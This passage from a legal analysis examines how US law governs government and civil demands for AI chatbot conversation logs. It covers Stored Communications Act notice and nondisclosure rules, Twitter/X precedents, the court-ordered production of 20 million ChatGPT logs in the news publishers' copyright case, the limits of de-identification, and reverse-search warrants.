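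Lawyers' own prompts have received even stronger protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI sought the prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had used to test ChatGPT before suing for copyright infringement. A magistrate judge ordered the plaintiffs to produce all of them. The district judge reversed that order, according to Colorado Lawyer, because the prompts contained the lawyers' "mental impressions and opinions" about how to question the model. The plaintiffs had to produce only the prompts used for the examples in their complaint. Another federal court made the same distinction in *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025).

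In both cases, the lawyers had typed their prompts into the other side's product. If accepting a provider's terms automatically waived work product protection, these lawyers should have lost it.

Other courts may be stricter about material that belongs to someone else. The Delaware Court of Chancery has warned that putting an opponent's confidential documents into an "open" AI tool counts as disclosing them to a third party.

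### What do the AI companies' terms allow?

The main AI companies all reserve some right to use or disclose conversations, but they differ in ways that could matter in court.

Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* reports that Google trains its models on consumer chats and warns users not to enter confidential information they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Google also allows disclosure when reasonably necessary to respond to legal process or an enforceable government request. According to the article, the training and the warning are enough to waive privilege. Such a direct warning would also make it harder for a user to claim surprise at human review.

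OpenAI's law enforcement policy treats both sides of a conversation as content, which covers "text or files input or output" through its services, as quoted by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025). Two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy while outside contractors read millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If the allegation is true, more people see the chats than users expect, but it would also suggest that users never knowingly agreed to that exposure.

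In 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans to choose whether their chats could train its models. xAI has also let Grok users opt out of training, though its policy on legal demands is looser than OpenAI's.

Because companies revise these terms often, a court should look at the version that applied when the user wrote the prompt, as Gorsuch did with Google's agreement in *Chatrie*. It should also check the user's settings and whether the account belonged to an individual or a business.

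So far, a provider's terms have mattered more when the legal test concerns confidentiality or the company's own rights in the data than when the question is whether the government needs a warrant.

| Case | What the terms or contract allowed | Did that decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks order (2011) | Twitter could collect IP addresses and disclose account information | Partly. Buchanan treated the click as a contract, O'Grady as evidence |
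| *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008) | YouTube could use and display users' videos | No. The terms did not amount to consent under the SCA |
| *Flagg* (2008) | Detroit could ask its pager company for messages | Yes. That right gave the city control, and so a duty to produce them |
| *Warshak* (2010) | NuVox could access information to run and protect its service | No, though broader monitoring might have mattered |
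| *Pina* (2024, under review) | Snap and Meta could use customers' information for their own purposes | Yes. It took the companies outside the SCA |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google could use location data and share it with law enforcement | No for the majority. For Gorsuch, other terms helped the user |
| *Heppner* (2026) | Anthropic could train on chats and disclose them to third parties | Partly. It undermined confidentiality, but privilege had other problems |

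## Who is told, and who can object?

Users can contest a demand for their data only if they know about it. In the WikiLeaks case, the order barred Twitter from telling anyone about it until Magistrate Judge Buchanan unsealed it at the company's request. Three users challenged the order 21 days later. Twitter also told Malcolm Harris, the Brooklyn Bridge protester, about the Manhattan prosecutors' subpoena four days after they sent it, according to Sciarrino, and waited for the judge to rule before handing anything over.

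Twitter's policy was to notify users of demands for their data unless a statute or court order prevented it. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) did not require this notice, and Sciarrino declined to say whether Twitter's notice to Harris might have broken some other law.

### When must the government tell the user?

The U.S. Code requires the government to notify the user only when it seeks contents without a warrant.

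This makes some sense, since a judge has already approved a warrant, while the user's objection may be the only check on a subpoena. But major providers now insist on a warrant for the contents of private messages, so the government can usually read them without having to tell the user.

Even when the government must give notice, it can often delay it. Section 2705, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, allows delays of up to 90 days, with extensions of up to 90 days each. For a 2703(d) order, a judge has to approve the first delay. For a subpoena, a senior agent or prosecutor need only certify in writing that notice might cause harm. When the delay ends, the government must send the user a copy of the demand, explain what the inquiry is about, and say who authorized the delay.

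### How nondisclosure orders work

A delay stops only the government's own notice. The provider may still tell the user unless a court issues a nondisclosure order under section 2705(b). A judge must issue one on finding "reason to believe" that telling anyone about the demand will result in one of five harms:

- danger to someone's life or physical safety
- flight from prosecution
- destruction of or tampering with evidence
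- intimidation of potential witnesses
- serious jeopardy to an investigation, or undue delay of a trial

The statute sets no maximum length. A 2017 Justice Department policy advises prosecutors to seek no more than a year.

A user who doesn't know about the demand cannot challenge its secrecy, so any challenge is left to the provider. Twitter, now X, has taken two such challenges to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit), losing the first and winning the second.

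### The warrant for Donald Trump's account

On January 17, 2023, Special Counsel Jack Smith obtained a warrant for data and records connected to the Twitter account @realDonaldTrump. He was investigating efforts to overturn the 2020 presidential election. A nondisclosure order barred Twitter for 180 days from telling Trump or anyone else about the warrant.

According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *In re Sealed Case* (2023), Twitter missed the January 27 deadline. On February 1, it told prosecutors that it would not comply until a judge had decided whether the nondisclosure order was lawful. Twitter did not dispute the warrant itself. It argued that the First Amendment gave it a right to speak to its user. It also argued that Trump might want to claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications confidential, and that he could do so before prosecutors got the data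 only if someone told him about the warrant.

The district court dealt with Twitter's refusal first, holding the company in contempt on February 7 and giving it until 5 p.m. that day to produce everything. After that, Twitter would owe $50,000 for the first day, and the fine would double each day. Twitter finished producing the records on the evening of February 9, 51 hours late. The court counted this as three days, so the fines of $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000 came to $350,000.

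The D.C. Circuit upheld all of this. It assumed that the nondisclosure order had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for restrictions on speech. That test requires the government to have a compelling interest and to show that no less restrictive alternative would work about as well. The judges found that keeping the investigation secret was a compelling interest. They thought the order was narrow enough because it lasted 180 days and covered only the warrant, which Twitter knew about only because the government had served it. Twitter had suggested telling one of Trump's representatives in confidence, but the judges did not want courts to have to decide which representatives they could trust.

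The court also held that the lower court could enforce the warrant before ruling on the nondisclosure order. Otherwise, providers could delay investigations by challenging such orders. The court accepted that a judge could decide both questions together, but said the law did not require it.

If a provider wins its challenge to a nondisclosure order after handing over the data, the user learns of the demand too late to stop investigators from reading it. This is a serious problem for users with a legal privilege to protect. The D.C. Circuit recognized that other account holders might have attorney-client privilege to assert. Such claims are more likely with chat logs, since people use chatbots to prepare for meetings with their lawyers.

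By June 2023, so much about the investigation was public that the government agreed to let Twitter tell Trump. The government had then held his data for more than four months.

The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case. Four of its judges wrote separately that the company's First Amendment arguments were "important and may warrant further review", according to a Supreme Court filing by X Corp. (2024). On October 7, 2024, the Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal, as Whitehurst (2024) reported in *Supreme Court refuses to hear appeal from X tied to Trump election-interference*. That refusal sets no precedent. By then X had paid the fine and was no longer contesting it, and Trump had never asserted any privilege, according to Stohr, in *Musk’s X Rejected by Supreme Court Over Secret DOJ Trump Warrant*.

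### X defeats a blanket order

X's second challenge concerned a nondisclosure order that a magistrate judge had signed before prosecutors issued the subpoena. In December 2023, she allowed prosecutors in Washington to attach the order to any subpoena for user records they issued in one investigation over the next year. They could use it with any provider and any account, as long as they decided each time that disclosure would cause harm. In January 2024, they attached it to a grand jury subpoena for records about two X users.

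In July 2025, the D.C. Circuit held that the order violated the SCA. The statute requires the court to find reason to believe that disclosure will cause harm, but the magistrate judge had left that decision to prosecutors. Her own findings took up two lines. The appeals court pointed out that circumstances can change in a year. By the time prosecutors send a subpoena, a suspect might be dead or in custody, and so unable to flee. The subpoenas might also concern people who played only a minor part in the events.

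The ruling should help AI users, because prosecutors could have attached the same order to a subpoena to an AI company. But a judge can still cover several existing subpoenas with one order, and the court did not rule out all orders covering future ones. It also did not decide X's First Amendment argument.

Users who eventually learn of a demand may never find out why a judge kept it secret. In February 2026, the D.C. Circuit refused to unseal most of the government's applications for nondisclosure orders in a 2017 grand jury investigation of a Senate lawyer, Jason Foster. Google had told him about a subpoena for his data. The investigation had closed long before, but the court held that the rule on grand jury secrecy still applied. In *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox*, Rosen and Sujeeth (2026) conclude that the best time to challenge secrecy is when the court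 issues the order. At that point, usually only the provider can object.

### Why couldn't Harris object?

Even a user who receives notice may lack standing to challenge a subpoena. Sciarrino denied Harris standing based on New York cases in which bank customers could not challenge subpoenas to their banks because the records belonged to the bank. Twitter's terms gave it a license to copy, publish and distribute what users posted, so Sciarrino concluded that Harris's tweets "were not his".

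That conclusion is doubtful, because a license normally lets someone use a thing that still belongs to somebody else. The conclusion is even harder to defend after *Chatrie*.

Harris also asked to intervene, or join the proceedings over the subpoena. Under New York's rules, he had a right to do so only if the court's decision might bind him. Sciarrino found that it would not, because the order required only Twitter to act. He also refused to let Harris in as a matter of discretion, reasoning that investigations always harm someone's interests. This left Harris, who had the most to lose, with no formal role.

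That left Twitter to object in its own name, although the SCA gives companies little reason to take that trouble.

### Twitter protects an anonymous critic

In 2022, Twitter successfully challenged a subpoena for the identity of a user who never came to court. The user's anonymous account, @CallMeMoneyBags, had posted tweets in October 2020 that mocked the private equity investor Brian Sheth and included photographs of women. The company Bayside Advisory claimed the copyright in the photographs and subpoenaed Twitter under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets a copyright owner subpoena an online service for an alleged infringer's identity without first filing a lawsuit.

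A magistrate judge in California ordered Twitter to comply, but District Judge Vince Chhabria reversed that decision in *In re DMCA § 512(h) Subpoena to Twitter*. He held that because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, Bayside had to show a plausible infringement claim and a need for the name that outweighed the harm of exposing the critic. Bayside met neither requirement, because the tweets appeared to be fair use (a lawful use of copyrighted material without permission) and Chhabria was concerned that Bayside might be connected to Sheth.

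He did not hold the user's absence against them. He reasoned that an anonymous critic might not receive the notice or might be unable to afford a lawyer, and might give up speaking instead.

An AI company could cite this ruling to show that a provider can defend an absent user's rights. But Chhabria was protecting someone's freedom to criticize a powerful person publicly and anonymously. A question to a chatbot has no public audience, so the company would probably need to rely more on privacy than on anonymous speech.

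### Would section 2704 help a chatbot user?

The WikiLeaks users had no way to challenge the order under the SCA because it sought only records. Prompts and model outputs are probably contents, so a demand for them looks more promising under section 2704, which lets some users ask a court to cancel a demand. But a chatbot user would have to meet several conditions:

1. The SCA covers the AI company, and the demand comes from the government. A spouse's subpoena in a divorce does not count.
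2. The government uses a subpoena or 2703(d) order. A warrant does not trigger the section.
3. On District Judge O'Grady's reading, the government has also told the company to make a backup copy of the chats. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2704* reproduces the text, under which the government "may" require a copy but doesn't have to.
4. The government notifies the user. It has three days to do so after the company confirms that it has made the copy, according to Justia's *Backup preservation* (2013), but it can delay this notice too.
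5. The user files a challenge within 14 days of the notice, a deadline set out in Justia's *2002 US Code* (2002) and unchanged since 1986.

A user who manages to challenge the demand will still probably lose. The court must reject the challenge if it finds reason to believe that the inquiry is legitimate and the chats are relevant to it. The government can sometimes respond in a filing that only the judge sees, and the user cannot appeal immediately.

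The second condition rules out most cases, since OpenAI (2026), like other major providers, requires a warrant for content. If Pfefferkorn is right that the SCA itself requires a warrant for prompts and replies, section 2704 should never apply to them. It might still matter at xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), whose looser guidelines also mention subpoenas.

A user who learns of a government warrant can still object on constitutional or privilege grounds, as the defendant in *United States v. Kim* did over his ChatGPT records.

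### ChatGPT users try to intervene

Civil lawsuits raise the same problem on a much larger scale. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in the news publishers' copyright lawsuits. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves.

Two users asked to intervene, and Wang turned both down. The first had filed on behalf of his company without a lawyer, which federal courts do not allow. The second, Aidan Hunt, argued that the order violated users' constitutional rights and created a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang answered in June that ordering a private company to keep data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit did not create such a program.

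Hunt's description exaggerated the order, since it required OpenAI to store the chats but not to show them to anyone. Users had a stronger reason to be heard in November, when Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chat logs. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) points out that nobody had asked or notified the people who wrote them. OpenAI told Wang that its users had "no opportunity to defend their information from disclosure".

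OpenAI was right about that, but as the defendant it also had its own reasons to keep evidence from the publishers. Users cannot count on a company's interests matching theirs. Techdirt reports that in a separate copyright case, Anthropic agreed to hand over chat logs in negotiations with the plaintiffs.

### People with nobody to object for them

Wang relied on two protections for the users in the sample. OpenAI would remove identifying details from the logs, and a court order would limit what the lawyers could do with them. Removing those details protects users' privacy but makes it harder for them to object, because they can't tell whether the sample includes their chats. To notify them, OpenAI might have to link the logs to their accounts again.

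This matters more because de-identification doesn't always work. Techdirt describes a chat the Washington Post published in which a user asks for help with a complaint about her husband. She wrote that he was threatening to kill her and planned to leave for Kuwait. The newspaper had removed the names, but someone who knew the couple might still recognize them. A judge could reduce the problem by requiring public notice to all users or appointing a lawyer to argue for them.

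The husband in that chat, however, may never have used ChatGPT. In the 47,000 conversations the Post examined, users had typed more than 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers. Some appeared to be private contact details for administrators at a religious school in Minnesota. The SCA's notice rules cover only a "subscriber or customer", and an AI company may have no reliable way to reach anyone else.

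People described in someone else's chat would also struggle to make a Fourth Amendment claim. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), the Supreme Court held that passengers could not challenge the search of a car in which they had no privacy interest. The SCA lets any "person aggrieved" by a knowing or intentional violation sue for damages, but only after the disclosure, and the person would first have to find out about it.

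Dead users depend on their families, their estates or the company to object for them. Massachusetts' highest court held in *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017) that the representatives of a dead man's estate could consent under the SCA to the release of his email. An executor might oppose a demand for a user's messages, but might instead want them disclosed, perhaps as evidence against the company. Courts may also give a dead user's privacy little weight, as in *Pina*. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the defendants, including OpenAI, asked to keep the dead shooter's ChatGPT logs secret.

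### What do the AI companies promise?

OpenAI promises to notify users before it gives their data to a government, unless the law prohibits notice. It also makes exceptions for some emergencies and for cases where notice would be counterproductive, such as when someone has broken into the account. If a nondisclosure order prevents notice, OpenAI tells the user after the order expires.

OpenAI's promise to notify users about civil subpoenas is less firm. OpenAI (2026) says it will notify them before disclosure "where legally possible and appropriate", and the word "appropriate" leaves the company a lot of discretion. It may also object if the person demanding the data has not first tried to get it from the user through discovery. That would help the user, who could then review the chats before handing them over.

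Anthropic also notifies users of government requests unless it believes the law forbids this or a rare exception applies, such as an emergency or a risk to a child. Its policy doesn't specify that notice will come before disclosure. For business accounts, it generally asks the government to approach the customer first, so an employee may learn of a demand only if the employer chooses to tell them.

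These are company policies, which can change. Demands are also rising quickly, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and the two companies' half-yearly reports. The numbers in parentheses show how many requests led to disclosure, where published.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
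| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI received about 11 times as many requests for content in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2024. The totals are still small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. X told the D.C. Circuit that it receives thousands of subpoenas, court orders and warrants a year. When Anthropic updated its transparency page on July 23, 2026, its newest report was still the one for late 2025.

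The figures cover only government requests, so they exclude the 20 million logs in the copyright litigation. US law also lets the companies report national security demands only in broad ranges, such as the 0 to 249 that OpenAI reported for the second half of 2025. Neither company's report for that period shows how many requests came with a nondisclosure order or how many users received notice.

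## How much of the record can be demanded?

Every demand to Twitter described so far targeted particular accounts. The WikiLeaks order covered eight names and a little over 13 months. The Brooklyn Bridge subpoena covered three and a half months of one protester's tweets. A judge could tell from either one whose data it covered and roughly how much.

Some demands to AI companies differ in that they do not specify an account. The news publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement obtained millions of conversations involving users they could not name and did not suspect of anything. In a criminal case, Homeland Security agents had a suspect's prompts but not his account, so they asked OpenAI to find it.

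### Chats that users had deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI on December 27, 2023, and other publishers followed. They alleged that OpenAI had kept deleting a significant portion of its ChatGPT logs since that date, according to Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's order in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025). At a January 2025 conference, OpenAI resisted a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing its users' wishes and privacy laws that provide for deletion, Wang wrote in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025).

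On May 13, she ordered OpenAI to preserve the logs it would otherwise have deleted, and soon refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many such users there are. People also delete chats about illnesses and affairs, and the order covered those too. When police ask a provider to preserve data under the Stored Communications Act (SCA), they normally name an account, whereas Wang's order suspended deletion across ChatGPT's consumer plans.

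OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved the following month, but it still had to keep chats it had already set aside. Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the publishers asked the court to keep barring OpenAI from permanently deleting such chats.

### From 1.4 billion chats to 20 million

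OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations. It compresses them for long-term storage, after which only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. In a brief to Stein, OpenAI (2025) said it would have to decompress all of them to find every chat that mentions the Times. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample, but they disagreed about its size and how much of it the publishers could see.

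| Date | Number of chats | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1.4 billion | The publishers proposed a sample of this size |
| June 2025 | 20 million | OpenAI offered this as a maximum |
| July 2025 | 120 million | The publishers asked Wang to compel a larger sample |
| August 2025 | 20 million | The publishers, who had accepted OpenAI's figure but might still ask for more, chose the chats |
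| October 2025 | Perhaps 200 to 1,200 | OpenAI proposed to produce only chats connected with the plaintiffs' works |
| November 2025 | 20 million | Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample |

The October estimate uses a figure from the publishers' expert, who expected between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations to be of this kind. OpenAI wanted to find these conversations with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in an article. It offered to analyze the rest of the sample with classifiers, software that sorts chats by type, so that nobody on the other side would read those chats.

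The publishers accused OpenAI of going back on a promise to hand over the full sample, and OpenAI denied making one. In a two-page *Order* dated November 7, 2025, Wang did not settle that dispute because she thought full production was appropriate either way. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why two safeguards were not enough: its removal of identifying details, and the existing protective order, which limits what lawyers may do with evidence.

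She also cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers received a full sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered that sample, so the judge in that case had not considered how forcing a company to produce one would affect users' privacy. On December 3, Wang refused to reconsider. The next day, she told OpenAI to give the same logs to the authors suing it.

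OpenAI had already taken its objection to Stein on November 24, while it was asking Wang to reconsider. In an updated brief on December 10, it called the production "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal trial court. It also noted that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own logs from a tool built on OpenAI's models, and asked why the newspaper's private information should get more protection than that of people outside the lawsuit. One answer is that the Times had claimed reporters' privilege, which protects newsgathering. But a freelance journalist whose chats were in the sample might have had the same privilege without getting a chance to claim it.

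Stein rejected the objection on January 5, 2026.

### Why did unrelated chats matter?

OpenAI's main defense is fair use. To decide whether copying qualifies, courts consider its purpose and its effect on the market for the original, among other factors. OpenAI argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the plaintiffs' works. The publishers could not test that claim by reading only the chats that relate to their works.

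Suppose OpenAI's searches had found 1,000 chats containing passages from articles. The publishers could have read those but learned nothing from the other 19,999,000. Some of these might compete with a newspaper without copying a sentence, for example when ChatGPT summarizes the coverage of a city council meeting in its own words. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explained that logs from a broad range of queries could show whether ChatGPT's answers substitute for the originals.

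OpenAI's classifiers could have counted the chats about news without exposing their text. Wang had told the parties to use classifiers on a different set of OpenAI's logs to avoid privacy problems. But OpenAI would have controlled the sorting. When one side controls the search tools, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

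A judge could have dealt with that by starting with classifiers and letting the publishers read a smaller random sample to check them. Stein did not require this. He held that OpenAI had cited no authority that required Wang to choose the least burdensome method or to explain why she rejected its proposal. He could overturn her ruling only if it was clearly erroneous or contrary to law. His decision therefore shows that a judge may order the full sample, but another judge could reasonably have ordered less.

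#### Did users disclose their chats voluntarily?

OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), an insider trading case in which a trial judge ordered the defendants to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations. The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Stein, held that the judge had gone too far. Disclosing everything could expose "irrelevant, and potentially highly personal" conversations of hundreds of people who had nothing to do with the case.

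Stein thought the people whom the government had recorded secretly, and perhaps illegally, had much stronger privacy interests than ChatGPT users. The users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI (quoted in Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, 2026), and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep the logs.

The comparison is fair, but it does not fully justify the decision. A user who tells OpenAI about a divorce has not chosen to tell the Times' lawyers. *Rajaratnam* was also concerned with irrelevant conversations, and that concern applies however they were recorded. Stein could set that concern aside only because he accepted Wang's finding that the whole sample was relevant.

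He treated the users as keeping some privacy despite their choice. He found that Wang had "adequately balanced" their interests against the relevance of the logs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He relied on the protective order, the removal of identifying details, and the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million. OpenAI said the publishers could search the logs but could copy or print only what was directly relevant.

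OpenAI's brief to Stein argued that the demand was disproportionate to the needs of the case. Neither the brief nor Wang's November order cited the SCA, so this dispute did not test whether the SCA would let an AI company refuse such a demand.

### More logs and a request for sanctions

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, after agreeing with the plaintiffs on how to remove identifying details. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quoted the order. The logs predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That makes them more likely to contain copied text. Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US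 copyright cases* (2026) described them as "recently discovered".

With the first sample, this comes to 108 million logs, close to the 120 million that OpenAI resisted producing in July 2025. Microsoft, the other defendant, separately agreed to share 8.1 million logs from its Copilot assistant.

Wang also found that Vincent Monaco, who testified on OpenAI's behalf, had not prepared properly for his deposition, and ordered a second one. In May 2025, Monaco had declared that OpenAI had no mechanism to search a large set of logs for specific content. On July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions, arguing that his second deposition showed OpenAI had been able to run such searches and had already done so. The public version of their motion blacks out the testimony, so outsiders cannot judge how badly it conflicts with his earlier statement.

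The publishers made several other accusations:

- OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and some deletions continued after Wang's preservation order. In an earlier filing, the publishers put the loss in the month after the Times sued at about a third of all user conversations.
- OpenAI replaced millions of the chats they had chosen for the sample with other chats.
- It redacted the sample so heavily that the logs became "unusable". MediaPost's *Publishers ask judge to sanction OpenAI* reports their complaint that the redactions even removed the web addresses of their own articles.

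The news outlets want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to find that ChatGPT's outputs include "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. They also want the court to tell the jury about that finding and to make OpenAI pay some of their legal costs. The Times alone has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*.

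OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", as World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence* reported. In August, OpenAI told the court that the publishers were seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

If the publishers are right about the redactions, users have lost privacy for a sample that its recipients can barely use. If the court also grants the sanctions the publishers want, OpenAI will not be able to use the sample either.

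### When the provider is the defendant

These orders are a weak analogy for the Twitter cases. In the WikiLeaks investigation and the Brooklyn Bridge prosecution, Twitter held evidence about its users, but nobody had accused the company of wrongdoing. In the copyright litigation, OpenAI is a defendant. The publishers allege that ChatGPT's outputs are themselves infringing copies, so the chat logs are evidence of what OpenAI's product did.

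Which chats are relevant depends on the case. The publishers suing OpenAI want to know how ChatGPT behaves across many conversations, and OpenAI put ordinary use of ChatGPT in dispute by raising a fair use defense. In a prosecution of one person, a stranger's chats about gardening or tax returns would normally be irrelevant.

The purpose of a demand also affects whether names can be removed from the records. The publishers can study ChatGPT's answers without knowing who asked the questions. The investigators in the WikiLeaks case wanted names, addresses and connection records, so removing identifying details would have made the order pointless.

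Finally, a company that is not a party to the lawsuit has to bear less of the trouble and cost of producing evidence than a defendant whose own conduct is at issue. A party that sends a federal civil subpoena must take reasonable steps to avoid imposing an undue burden on the recipient, and a judge must protect a company that is not a party from significant expense.

So Stein's decision should not be much help to a litigant who wants one person's chats from OpenAI. It would be more useful to someone suing an AI company over its product. For example, a family alleging that a chatbot encouraged a suicide might seek a sample of other conversations to show that the company knew about the problem.

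### How well does de-identification work?

Wang and Stein both relied on de-identification. OpenAI's process removes names, contact information and identifying numbers. Two of its witnesses swore that the process was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify someone, such as medical details or trading strategies. On its public blog, however, OpenAI described the process as intended to remove identifying details "and other private information".

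OpenAI's main example of the danger was AOL, which released the search queries of about 650,000 users in 2006 without their names. Two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. AOL had given each user a number, so anyone could read all of a person's searches together. The ChatGPT sample is safer in that respect because it contains at most about one in a thousand of OpenAI's stored conversations. If the selection was roughly random, someone with 500 chats would probably have no more than one in the sample.

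However, software can now do much of the reporters' work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to match accounts belonging to the same person, including linking accounts on the discussion site Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. In their best result, the models found 68% of the true matches, and nine in ten of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none of the true matches at that level of accuracy.

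Those accounts contained far more text than a typical chat. A closer test is Li (2026), *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, which examined interviews that an AI model had conducted for Anthropic. Using widely available models with web search, Li linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works, and so to their authors. Scientists discussing their research are unusually easy to trace, so the 25% rate can't be applied to ChatGPT users in general. But even a rate of one chat in 10,000 would mean 2,000 traceable chats in a sample of 20 million.

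Removing names may also leave much of the private information in place. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical cases.

The publishers' lawyers have no obvious reason to identify users, and the protective order restricts what they can do with the logs. The greater danger is a leak or security breach that gives the logs to someone with a motive to do so. De-identification is therefore a reasonable safeguard for logs that remain under a court's control, but it would not make them safe to publish. Stricter redaction would help users, though it could remove more of the text the publishers need.

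### A warrant that began with two prompts

In 2025, a Homeland Security agent in Maine obtained a warrant for the records of a ChatGPT user whose account he could not name. According to Forbes, which reported the warrant that October, an undercover agent had been talking to the suspected administrator of a child exploitation site. The suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and shared a prompt about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. He also pasted in part of a comic poem that ChatGPT had written for him in the style of Donald Trump.

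Neither exchange had anything to do with the crime. The agents gave OpenAI the text so that the company could find the account it came from. The suspect had also told the undercover agent details about his own life, which also helped to identify him.

This was a reverse search because it started from prompts and looked for the matching user, but it was unusually narrow. The agents already had evidence against a particular person and knew he had received those replies. They lacked only the name of the account, much like police who know a suspect's Twitter handle but not who owns it.

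The warrant still matters for other users because it indicated that OpenAI can find an account from a prompt and reply. Pfefferkorn points out that OpenAI could then presumably list several accounts that entered the same prompt. She thinks a request for such a list would violate OpenAI's policy, which requires legal demands to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue".

The parties in the copyright case also dispute whether OpenAI could search a large set of logs for specific content. Monaco declared in 2025 that it could not, which would have made a reverse search of its whole archive impractical. If the publishers are right that it could, police have more reason to request such a search.

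### Searching for everyone who typed a prompt

In a broader reverse search, police would have a crime but no suspect. After a warehouse fire, they might ask an AI company to identify every user in the city who had asked how investigators detect an accelerant (a fuel used to spread a fire). If 200 people had, at most a few of them would have started the fire, and the rest might include insurance adjusters, crime novelists and chemistry students. Without other evidence, the chance that any one of them was the arsonist would be about 1 in 200.

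Police already make similar demands to Google. In a Denver arson case, they asked for everyone who had searched for the address of the burned house during the 15 days before the fire. A home address is a fairly selective search term, since few strangers have reason to look it up. A demand for everyone who asked a chatbot about accelerants would be much less selective. The scope could grow further if an AI company searched by meaning, because a demand for users who had "discussed arson" would include people who never typed the word.

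The law professor Paul Ohm expects reverse searches to spread to chatbots, which hold what he calls a "gold mine of evidence" about their users. In a 2026 paper discussed by Pfefferkorn, he argues that the SCA probably does not authorize these searches and that they probably violate the Fourth Amendment.

The SCA's wording gives the first objection some support. Its records provision refers to information "pertaining to a subscriber to or customer of" a service, which suggests that the government already has a particular person in mind. This wording is not conclusive, because the singular in federal statutes generally includes the plural unless the context indicates otherwise.

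The constitutional objection seems stronger, because a warrant requires probable cause. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for drugs, and they searched the customers too. The Supreme Court held that being in the tavern did not create probable cause to search each customer. A court could apply the same reasoning to people who happened to ask a similar question. The government would answer that the company's computers do the first search and investigators see only the matches. That argument is better when the matches are few and anonymous at first.

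*Chatrie* did not settle this dispute. The Supreme Court held that obtaining two hours of Google location history was a search, but it left the validity of the warrant to the lower court. It therefore did not say when police with no suspect can obtain a valid warrant for a reverse search, and it also did not address prompts.

In the meantime, the companies have considerable influence over how much they disclose. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States, according to Pfefferkorn. Google later changed how it stored location data so it could no longer answer them. Pfefferkorn urges AI companies to refuse overbroad demands from the start. The companies could also keep fewer chats, or store them in a form they cannot search across accounts.

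### One suspicion, three demands

Most demands will concern a known user, and their wording can greatly affect how much of the record they cover. Suppose a restaurant burns down on March 14. A former employee tells police that four days before the fire, the owner showed him a ChatGPT conversation about how investigators detect accelerants. The owner has used ChatGPT about five times a day for three years. Four of these conversations, all from that March, concern the fire.

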